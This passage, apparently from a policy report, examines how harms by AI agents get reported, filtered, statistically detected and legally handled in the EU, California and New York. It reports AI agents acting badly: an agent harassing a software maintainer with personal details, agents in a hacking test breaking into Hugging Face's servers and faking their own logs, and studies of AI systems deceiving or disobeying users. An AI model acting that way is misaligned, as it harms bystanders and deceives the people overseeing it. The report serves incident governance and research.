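Because so few harms lead to a formal report, researchers often rely on public databases, which are based mainly on news. By spring 2026, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions it had received. Most of the contributors the database had corresponded with had come across an article about an incident and submitted it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger database that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

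An incident is therefore most likely to enter these databases if it would make a good news story. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker, especially when AI is obviously to blame. Their example of what gets missed is a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

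The MJ Rathbun case had nearly everything that attracts coverage. The agent announced what it was, the target wrote well in English and had a blog, and the story was new. The hundredth such attack might get no coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI can increase the number of recorded incidents, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the number of victims could rise while the number of recorded incidents stays flat.

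Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, showed how much news-based databases can miss. They searched the social network X for posts about AI systems that deceived people or acted against their users' or developers' wishes. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected about 3.4 million posts, used language models to filter and score them, and identified 698 separate incidents. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these. Many were minor, and 516 received the lowest qualifying score. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh received the highest score.

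Searching social media for incidents also produces a biased sample. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that people on X are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, that employees may be unable to share what they see at work, and that less technical people may not realise that an agent's behaviour is unusual. The search included only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, because the researchers wanted transcripts as evidence. This requirement is harder for bystanders to meet, because a user can take a screenshot of an agent ignoring an instruction, but a bystander never sees the instruction. Accordingly, most of the paper's examples involve agents that disobeyed or misled their own users.

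A database devoted to agents has similar gaps. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and compiled 487 records. Of these, 285 were weaknesses that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved harm to anyone. The largest source was one independent security researcher's website. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding that website raised the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the number of records reflects who publishes and can't show how often agents fail.

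Kumar and colleagues also found 115 duplicates, but they warn that these can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. The New York duplicates in Liu and colleagues' method came from separate people who had each seen the same tree. But two articles about the same agent may exist because one journalist read the other's work, and a database editor may have found both with the same search.

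Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that companies made to the American financial regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%, partly because such filings exist to inform investors, and one incident rarely matters to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The filings also covered some kinds of risk far more than others. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms to others mainly when those people can impose costs on them, which few bystanders can.

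Researchers can correct for some of these biases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimating how late reports usually arrive, and using Google search trends to separate a real increase in harm from a burst of public attention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing harm with the amount of use, and giving no estimate where there is too little evidence. These corrections are most useful for tracking a known type of harm over time, and they can't reveal a type that nobody has reported.

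New York's parks department is considering a more direct remedy: sending inspectors to neighbourhoods where people are slow to report. A platform could likewise check a random sample of what agents post, and check more often in languages and communities that send it few complaints. It would find some of the harm that its users had not reported, and could compare the sample with its complaints to see whose reports were missing.

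## Mistaken, trivial and malicious reports and how to filter them

Random checks can find unreported harm, but they don't help with the reports that do arrive, many of which may be wrong. Suppose people have a million encounters with AI agents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and they report 5% of the harmful encounters and one in every 1,000 harmless ones. A complaint line would then receive 50 true reports and 999 false ones. Fewer than 5% of its reports would be true, even though people almost never complain about a harmless encounter.

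This happens because harmless encounters are so much more common. If *h* is the share of encounters that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful encounters that people report and *f* the share of harmless ones that they report, the share of reports that are true is

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

A simpler form might double both *r* and *f*, which would double the work without changing this share. Checking all 1,049 reports at 15 minutes each would take staff about 262 hours, or more than five hours per true report. Reducing *f* to one in 10,000 would leave about 100 false reports, and a third of all reports would be true.

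Some unhelpful reports are true but describe a trivial annoyance or repeat what the recipient already knows. Others are false. An honest mistake, such as blaming an agent for an email that a person wrote, needs a different response from a false report that a competitor files to get an agent shut down.

### How many reports prove useful

In late 2024, people in New Jersey and neighbouring states began reporting mysterious drones at night. The FBI and three other federal agencies said in a joint statement that December that more than 5,000 tips had produced only about 100 leads worth following up. The agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Most of these people probably meant well, but news coverage had prompted them to watch the sky and assume that whatever they saw was one of the mysterious drones. A well-publicised case of harassment by an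 AI agent could similarly lead people to blame agents for rude messages from humans.

Money and AI tools caused a different problem for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since 2019. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's submissions had described a genuine vulnerability, and about 20% were "AI slop", worthless AI-written text. Another 20 reports arrived in the first weeks of 2026, including seven within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. None described a vulnerability, though some described real bugs that took time to deal with. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the rewards at the end of January.

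By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, even though reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have helped by removing a reason to send guesses. But curl had also moved its reports to GitHub and then back to HackerOne (*curl security moves again*, 2026). People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same improvement. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools mattered more than anything curl had done.

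Better reports did not reduce the work. Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in early 2025, and the share that were genuine had tripled, so there were roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. The project stopped accepting reports for all of July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Since late October, it has asked people to post less serious vulnerabilities publicly, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. A complaint line for AI agents could likewise receive too many accurate reports for its staff to handle. They would also be unable to check whether a problem is real by running the code, as curl's developers can.

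Airports receive many complaints that are true but repetitive. Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman reports how many complaints it receives each quarter and how many it considers actionable. The table uses its *Quarterly Reports* to separate the most persistent complainants from everyone else.

| Quarter | Complaints | From the most persistent people | From everyone else | Actionable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
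| January–March 2025 | 3,080 | 2,947 (two people) | 133 | 39 |
| April–June 2025 | 3,711 | 3,611 (three people) | 100 | 35 |
| July–September 2025 | 16,649 | 16,527 (three people) | 122 | 59 |
| October–December 2025 | 4,128 | 4,004 (four people) | 124 | 51 |
| January–March 2026 | 632 | 415 (two people) | 217 | 39 |

One person made 14,598 complaints about aircraft noise between July and September 2025, while the number from everyone else barely changed during the year. Looking only at the totals would give the false impression that noise had become a crisis in the middle of the year and then almost disappeared. Only 0.4% of complaints in that busiest quarter were actionable, but the share rises to 48% without the three most persistent people, whose complaints the ombudsman had classed as non-actionable.

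Other airports have the same problem. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports that one household made 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints to Reagan National Airport, near Washington, in 2015, or nearly 19 a day. The man identified as the complainant disputes the number, according to Plane & Pilot's *Astronaut Files Thousands Of Airport Noise Complaints*. In Denver, one person who lived 30 miles from the airport made 73% of the complaints. Dublin Airport received 70,939 complaints from 615 people in 2024, and five people made 65% of the complaints, according to Travel Extra's *Just FIVE people filed 46,197 noise complaints to Dublin airport in 2024*. One person complained 7,535 times in a month.

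Dourado and Russell, who favour looser rules for supersonic aircraft, worry that a few determined callers have influenced noise rules. They have only circumstantial evidence, which is that the rules have become stricter over time. The concentration of complaints among a few people also doesn't show that everyone else is content, since some may have given up complaining.

People have more reason to fake a report if it can achieve a lot before anyone checks it, as copyright notices show. American websites usually remove material when somebody claims that it infringes copyright, because doing so protects them from liability. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated. It found that 4.2% targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and that 28.4% had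 features that raised questions about their validity. Most of these were probably software errors. But in 2023 Google sued two men whom it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to their competitors.

However, one company that monitors truck placards claimed on its website, which Strahilevitz cites, that more than 99% of the calls it logged were valid complaints. The company had an interest in reassuring its customers, and an operator who can't know what happened on the road may accept a false complaint as valid. For 99% of reports to be true in the hypothetical example, people would have to report only one in about two million harmless encounters.

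Strahilevitz had better evidence than the company's figure that the calls were genuine. A small minority of drivers received most of the complaints, and he reported that accident rates fell sharply after companies retrained or dismissed those drivers. Calls motivated by pranks or racial prejudice would be unlikely to single out the drivers who cause accidents. This is good evidence that many calls were genuine, although the share may have been well below 99% and the accident figures have the weaknesses discussed earlier. Misidentification is a bigger problem for reports about AI agents, since motorists rarely mistake something else for a truck.

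### What each filter costs

Suppose staff apply a filter that removes 90% of the false reports in the hypothetical example but also 20% of the true ones. This leaves 40 true reports and about 100 false ones, so 29% are true. A second, independent filter with the same rates leaves 32 true reports and 10 false ones, so 76% are true. Staff can now manage the workload, but they have discarded 18 of the 50 true reports. The most important thing to know about a filter is therefore whose reports it removes.

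**Identified reporters.** Placard companies generally refuse anonymous calls, and people who must give their names are probably less likely to lie. But a person being harassed may reasonably worry that the agent's operator will learn who complained, especially since MJ Rathbun used personal details to attack Shambaugh. Keeping names from the operator, as placard companies do, removes much of this risk.

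Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. To prevent this, a complaint line could ask for an official identity document, but that would exclude people who don't have one and people who don't think an abusive message justifies handing over a copy of their passport.

**Required evidence.** Stenberg also asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It makes more sense to ask for something staff can check, such as a link, an exact copy of a message or the time it arrived. Even these requirements favour some people over others. A rule that every complaint must include video, for example, would exclude a pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot and has no time to film it.

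Strict requirements could also favour dishonest reporters. Someone who wants to damage a competitor has time to prepare a convincing report, and AI tools can produce a realistic screenshot or log. A frightened person may send only two badly written sentences. Staff could accept the short report and ask for more details later. This takes them more time, but the person doesn't need to know in advance what evidence matters.

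**Merging duplicates.** The US Federal Aviation Administration counts both noise complaints and the people who make them. Its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025 (Q4)* (2026) lists five complaints from five people in Alaska, for example. Repeats can be easy to recognise. In 2024, 1,969 of Sacramento County's 2,181 complaints came from one ZIP code, and nearly all of those had the same general format, according to AviationPros' *Someone complained almost 2000 times about Mather Airport noise near Sacramento*.

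Duplicates are harder to interpret when people use AI to write them. Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving very detailed duplicates that humans writing separately would not have produced. Two people who ask similar models to examine the same code may report the same flaw in similar ways, so the second report adds little independent confirmation. One person can also use a model to write the same complaint in fifty different styles.

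Merging reports can also hide a continuing problem. If an agent sends somebody an abusive message every day for a month and they report each one, treating the thirty reports as one incident makes the harassment look trivial. Seattle's airport stopped writing out one caller's complaints in full and counted them at the end of each month, with the note "Same complaint over and over." If that caller had reported something new, the staff could easily have missed it. A complaint line should merge reports into one case but keep every date and message. It should also record how many different people reported the problem, since Liu and colleagues' method for estimating reporting rates depends on that number.

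**Discounting outliers and repeat accusers.** Strahilevitz thought software could deal with most malicious feedback. Online marketplaces can give less weight to an outlier, such as a single terrible rating of a seller whom everyone else praises. He would also have ignored repeated ratings of one driver by another, and discounted ratings between people who shared a home, school or employer. If a white driver gave a suspicious number of bad ratings to black drivers, the system could ignore that driver's ratings too, though it would need to record everyone's race to detect the pattern.

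He admitted that discounting outliers has a drawback, because a good seller sometimes behaves badly and a good driver sometimes makes mistakes. The drawback could be more serious for AI agents. An agent might deal politely with thousands of English speakers but send nonsense or insults to the few people who write to it in Somali. Their complaints would look like outliers, and software that discounted them would hide the fault.

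The rules about repeated and connected complaints fit agents badly as well. Strahilevitz argued that drivers in a large city should not expect to meet the same stranger repeatedly, so repeated ratings from one person are suspicious. But an agent can easily contact the same person every day, or work through a company's staff directory and draw complaints from many people with the same employer. Rules meant to protect drivers from a vindictive neighbour could therefore filter out genuine complaints about an agent.

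Comparing a report with the agent's logs could settle many disputes that no other filter can. If someone claims that an agent sent a threat at 14:03, the logs may contain the exact message or show that the agent was inactive. But the report may accuse the person who controls the logs. Even unaltered logs can be misleading because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out, an agent may run on several machines whose clocks disagree. Staff who reject every report that doesn't match the logs to the minute would reject some true ones. The paper also warns that logs could leak private data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

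How cautious staff need to be depends on how much harm their response would do if the complaint were false. Asking an operator to look into it does little harm, but suspending an account can shut down an innocent person's business. A few web hosts suspended accounts over false complaints that Canali and colleagues sent them. A complaint line could therefore send weakly supported reports to the operator and require better evidence before recommending a suspension. This would not help when the operator is the problem, but staff could keep the weak reports in case similar ones arrive later.

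### Judging many reports together

Strahilevitz expected individual mistakes to matter less as more people gave feedback. He cited the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns a group voting between a right and a wrong answer. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

Complaints differ from votes, however, because people who noticed nothing wrong rarely call. Callers may also share a prejudice. In a study that Strahilevitz cites, people who read descriptions of accidents judged male drivers more aggressive and female drivers more careless, although other data did not support the stereotype about women. If many people expect AI agents to be rude, a hundred callers could make the same mistake. Counting complaints is therefore useful only if the administrator knows roughly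 how many to expect when nothing unusual is happening.

Pooled reporting makes this comparison systematically. Dai and colleagues start with four decisions, which for agents might look like this:

- The *evaluated system* could be one version of a company's sales agent, or every agent that runs on OpenClaw.
- The *affected population* could be everyone those agents contact, including people who never chose to deal with them.
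- The *administrator*, who collects and analyses the reports, could be the company itself, a business that uses its agents or an outside body.
- The *trigger* is a result, fixed in advance, that makes the administrator act, for example by investigating a sudden rise in abusive messages.

The administrator also has to decide how far to trust the reports. Dai and colleagues suggest accepting them as they are, making explicit assumptions about who reports and why, or verifying some of them. Verifying a random sample is particularly useful because the administrator can then estimate how many reports are false. In the hypothetical example, staff could investigate a random 100 of the 1,049 reports. If five were true, the share of true reports overall would probably be between about 2% and 11%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would take about a tenth of the time needed to investigate every report,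 and it would show that the raw total was a very poor measure of how many reports were true.

### When a rise in reports should trigger an alarm

Suppose that an administrator normally receives 10 reports a month about an agent and would expect 20 if its harmful behaviour doubled. If reports arrive independently, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* reports with an average of *m* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. Dividing the chance for an average of 20 by the chance for an average of 10 gives the likelihood ratio:

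(e^(−20) × 20^*k*) / (e^(−10) × 10^*k*) = 2^*k* × e^(−10).

This ratio shows how much better a doubling explains the reports than normal behaviour does. After 10 reports it is about 0.05, which is strong evidence against a doubling. The ratio rises to about 12 after 18 reports and about 24 after 19, so if the administrator requires a ratio of at least 20, the nineteenth report triggers the alarm. The chance of 19 or more reports is 0.7% in a normal month and 62% if the harm has doubled, so the administrator would often notice a doubling within the month.

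Waiting until the end of the month would be wasteful if 19 reports arrived in the first week. But checking the numbers repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If an administrator ran a separate test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem if the administrator updates it continuously. After a fraction *t* of the month, it is 2^*k* × e^(−10*t*), so 12 reports in the first half of the month would be enough to trigger the alarm. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm. It implies that a gambler who starts with $1, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever having $20. If the agent hasn't changed, the likelihood ratio behaves like that gambler's money, so an administrator with a threshold of 20 can check it every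 hour for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theorem to test instead whether a particular group is making more than its expected share of the reports. Suppose that young men make up 10% of the people who receive a vaccine. An administrator might want to know whether they make more than 20% of the reports about a side effect, which is twice their share.

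The test starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new report. In a simple version, the money grows by 40% when the report concerns a young man and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. If young men make exactly 20% of the reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If they make half of them, the money grows by about 26% for every two reports and passes $20 after about 26 reports. These percentages are invented, and Dai and colleagues' test adjusts the size of its bets as it goes. An administrator who tests many groups needs a higher threshold, since each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

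Dai and colleagues applied their test to real American reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, which meant a threshold of 290. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The result is impressive, but they already knew which side effect to test for. A real administrator might have needed individual cases from doctors to know what to look for.

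### Bad reports, fake reports and unknown exposure

The myocarditis test also required an assumption about false reports. Young men might have made many reports because they were more likely to blame the vaccine for unrelated symptoms. Dai and colleagues assumed that no group's rate of false reports was more than twice the whole population's average rate of all reports, true or false. They acknowledge that the reports alone can't show whether this is true. If the administrator had allowed for three times the average rate instead, the test would have needed 80 reports to identify young men instead of 61. This delay is small because the effect was so large, and it would have been longer for a smaller effect.

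They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real applications from 2019. The aim was to find groups in which lenders often refused applicants with a healthy level of debt. In one simulation, these applicants were the most likely to complain. In another, applicants struggling with debt complained the most, so many complaints had little to do with the harm the test was meant to find.

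These misplaced complaints brought the alarm forward, so a fast alarm can be a sign of bad data. At the lowest threshold for over-representation, the betting test raised its first alarm after 403 reports on average, compared with 638 when the complaints were better. The groups it identified from the misplaced complaints were slightly less badly affected. A quicker, approximate test sometimes did much worse. In one setting with misplaced complaints, the first group it identified had, on average, suffered the harm only 5% more often than the general population, compared with 68% more often when the complaints were better.

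In the Poisson example, however, a steady stream of false reports makes an increase in harm harder to detect. Suppose that 8 of the 10 reports in a normal month are false. If the harm doubles, the true reports increase from 2 to 4, and the total increases only from 10 to 12. The likelihood ratio becomes 1.2^*k* × e^(−2), so the ratio reaches 20 in a single month only if there are at least 28 reports, which would happen less than once in 10,000 months. Evidence accumulated over several months would typically trigger the alarm after about 16 months, compared with less than a month if every report were true. Filtering therefore still matters when an administrator pools reports, provided that the same filters apply before and after the change.

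Deliberate fakes are more dangerous because each extra report doubles the likelihood ratio in the original example. After 10 genuine reports in a normal month, nine fake ones would raise the ratio from 0.05 to 24 and trigger the alarm. Dublin's most persistent complainant, who averaged 243 complaints a day, could file nine in less than an hour. Counting people instead of complaints would stop that person, but not someone with nine accounts, and the men Google sued allegedly had at least 65. Ville's inequality doesn't help, because it limits only the false alarms that happen by chance.

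Operators could also send fake reports to hide harm. If an agent drew 10 genuine complaints a month and its operator secretly added 10 more, the administrator would come to regard 20 as normal. If the genuine complaints then doubled, the total would rise by only half. An administrator can guard against both kinds of manipulation by verifying a random sample of reports every month, including quiet months, and by investigating alarms instead of treating them as proof of harm. Nineteen reports are few enough to check them all.

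Even if every report is genuine, the administrator may not know how many encounters the reports came from. If a company doubles the number of people its agent contacts, complaints should double even though each encounter is as safe as before. A news story can also make people more likely to complain, as the drone sightings showed. If the normal number of reports rises from 10 to 15 a month without the administrator's knowledge, the chance of reaching the threshold of 19 in an ordinary month increases from 0.7% to 18%.

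Vaccine regulators can allow for this because they know how many people have received each vaccine, and their age and sex. Dai and colleagues' test depends on such figures for the affected population. Nobody has them for the people whom AI agents contact, and operators often don't know who those people are. Companies that run many agents could at least publish how many messages their agents send or websites they visit each month. An administrator could then compare complaints per million messages. An anonymous hobbyist with one agent is unlikely to publish anything, so the administrator would still have to judge each complaint about that agent on its own evidence.

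## Who must receive a report and act on it

Even a well-supported report has to reach someone who can act on it and has a reason to. Possible recipients differ in whether they can identify the agent or stop it, and in what they lose by ignoring the report.

| Recipient | Can it identify the agent? | Can it stop the agent? | What does it lose by doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Usually, from its own records | Yes, and it can also correct a single instruction | Customers, if it is a business; perhaps nothing, if it is anonymous |
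| Platform | It knows the account, but often not the person behind it | Only on its own service | Little, unless the case attracts publicity or legal pressure |
| Model vendor | It knows its customers, but someone has to match the agent to its logs | It can cut off its own model, but the operator may switch to another | Little, unless its reputation suffers |
| Independent database | Only from public information | No | Nothing |
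| Regulator | It may be able to demand records from companies | Sometimes, through an order, fine or recall | Little, apart from public criticism |

If an agent has posted something harmful, the platform is usually the best place to start, because its staff can see the post and remove it without finding the operator. A regulator is slower, but it can give the other recipients a reason to act, as NHTSA did when it asked Waymo about the school buses in Austin.

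*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that control over an agent is often divided, so stopping it in one place may leave it running elsewhere. GitHub could have suspended MJ Rathbun's account, but the software would still have been running on its operator's machine. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. He found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. Where someone could have stopped it, legal authority or a responsible institution was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means.

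The 80% may be too high, since a company can switch off a system without telling anyone. But the finding about agents suggests that a legal duty to act on reports would not be enough if the recipient could not stop one agent without stopping many others. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Shutting down a model to stop one abusive agent would likewise cut off the model's other users.

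A more radical option would be to let bystanders stop agents themselves. Perez compares agents with escalators, which anybody may stop by pressing a red button. The button works because the danger is usually obvious and pressing it is generally safe, but people do not always use it. In February 2026, a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. People can also injure other passengers by pressing it for no good reason. A public stop button for AI agents would be even easier to abuse, because a competitor could press it from anywhere. Bystanders will therefore usually have to ask someone else to act, and the law determines whether that person has to listen.

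### The right to complain in Europe

The European Union gives the public the broadest right to complain. Under Article 85 of its AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether AI systems comply. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or to have suffered harm. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article as it stood after amendments in July 2026.

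The authority must take complaints into account in its monitoring and handle them under its own procedures, according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). But Article 85 does not require it to reply, investigate the particular case or finish by a certain date. A national authority could promise these things in its procedures, so the handling of complaints may vary by country.

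The complaint also has to be about a breach of the Act, and much harmful behavior does not breach it. An insulting message from an agent may break none of the Act's rules. However, the Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Someone who received the message from an agent posing as a human could therefore complain that it hid being an AI. Breaches of the transparency rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The Act's duties for those who use AI systems do not apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so they may not cover hobbyists like MJ Rathbun's operator.

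Companies have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident to the authority within 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies, and 15 days in any other case. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, must inform the provider immediately and then the authority. A bystander could start this process by telling either one about an incident it had missed.

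This duty will have little effect for some time, because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for those systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The rules for AI in products such as toys will follow in 2028. The amendments kept the right to complain, so at the end of 2026 Europeans can complain about a breach, but companies have little obligation to report incidents themselves.

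### Public reports in California and New York

California has a channel specifically for reports about advanced AI, and anyone can use it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which are those that require more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially.

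The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

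A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

A member of the public who reports an incident must explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider would rarely know. The office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the law does not require it to reply to anyone. Large developers, however, must send monthly updates to employees who report a danger through the company's internal process.

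Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation of the law can cost them up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can seek these penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The state faces no similar penalty if it ignores a report from the public.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether anyone uses the channel, and nobody can obtain the reports through a public-records request. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals every year. California's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January as the first due date. The totals will cover incidents the office has reviewed, so the public's reports might not appear if the office chose not to review them. It would be more useful to publish how many reports the public sent, how many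 the office read and what happened next.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model. This provision is less prominent than others in the law, but it may be more useful to bystanders. It gives them somewhere to write if they know whose model an agent uses, although the developer doesn't have to answer.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027. The state could fine developers up to $1 million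 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these penalties do not give a bystander a right to an answer. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Harms that fall below the thresholds

Few harms that bystanders are likely to experience would meet either the European or the Californian definition. Only the last case in this table has had an official answer. The answers for the others come from applying the definitions to typical facts.

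| Harm | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent publishes an insulting article about a volunteer | Unlikely, because such an agent is not normally high-risk | No |
| An agent overwhelms a small company's website | Unlikely, because the website is not critical infrastructure | No, because the damage is far below $1 billion |
| An agent cancels a stranger's airline seat | Unlikely, because the harm is not serious enough | No |
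| A pedestrian trips over a delivery robot and needs stitches | Probably not, unless the injury is serious | Only if loss of control of a frontier model caused it |
| AI agents break into another company's servers during a test | Unlikely, because the developer was testing them, not supplying a high-risk system | No, according to a state official |

The last row describes the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 also did not cover incidents, revealed later, in which agents from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

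The Hugging Face case came closest to meeting the definition that involves deception, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is debatable whether the exception for tests applies, since the agents were in a test meant to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. To qualify, the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If officials can conclude that such a large attack does not qualify, a person's report of a few abusive emails almost certainly would not either.

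The thresholds also exclude harm that an agent spreads over many people. An agent that cost each victim $200 would need more than five million victims in a single incident to cause over $1 billion in damage. A high threshold makes sense for an emergency office, which should not spend its time on rude messages, but it means that California's public channel cannot replace an ordinary complaint line, even though anyone can use it.

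In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but these are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also treats how to triage incident reports as a question California still has to settle. Wider reporting duties for companies would reveal more incidents, but bystanders would benefit more directly if the state had to read their reports.

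### What databases do with a submission

People whose cases fall below the legal thresholds can still submit them to a voluntary database. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, which is broad enough for most complaints. AIAAIC, another public collection, also takes submissions, but its definition of an incident includes only events that become public. Harassment by an agent in private messages would not qualify until someone made it public.

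The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues describe, is the most relevant to AI agents and has the clearest rules. Its *Submit an incident* (2026) invites anyone who has seen an agent cause a real problem to send a source and a description of up to 2,000 characters. The source should ideally be a company's security notice, a researcher's account, a court filing or a news report. A curator retrieves the source and looks for a sentence that confirms what happened. If the submission passes, the curator classifies the incident by type, cause and outcome and gives it a permanent number. Submitters can ask to remain anonymous.

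A first-hand witness can easily fail this test. Suppose an agent sends someone twenty threatening emails. The recipient has better evidence than most journalists would, but no public page for a curator to retrieve. They could post the emails online, but this might expose private details or provoke more harassment.

The registry quarantines submissions that it cannot verify and leaves them out of its statistics. When Kumar and colleagues analysed it, it held 52 such leads and 487 accepted records. The rule makes sense for a research catalogue, because other people can check every entry. But it tests only whether a claim is public, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a source and a quotation are not independent proof. The registry could therefore accept a company's misleading account of its own incident, yet have to quarantine a truthful report from someone with the original emails.

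A database could reduce this problem by letting witnesses submit messages privately and marking those cases as unpublished. Curators could check an email's headers to see where it came from, and hold the case until similar ones arrived. This would take more staff, but CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* notes that AI incident databases rely heavily on volunteers and inconsistent donations.

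A database has no power over agents, and more money would not change that. The registry promises on its page to check, classify and number an incident, but not to contact the operator or find out whether the harm has stopped. A bystander should submit a case there to help researchers and future victims, and complain elsewhere to get the agent stopped.

### What nine other industries suggest

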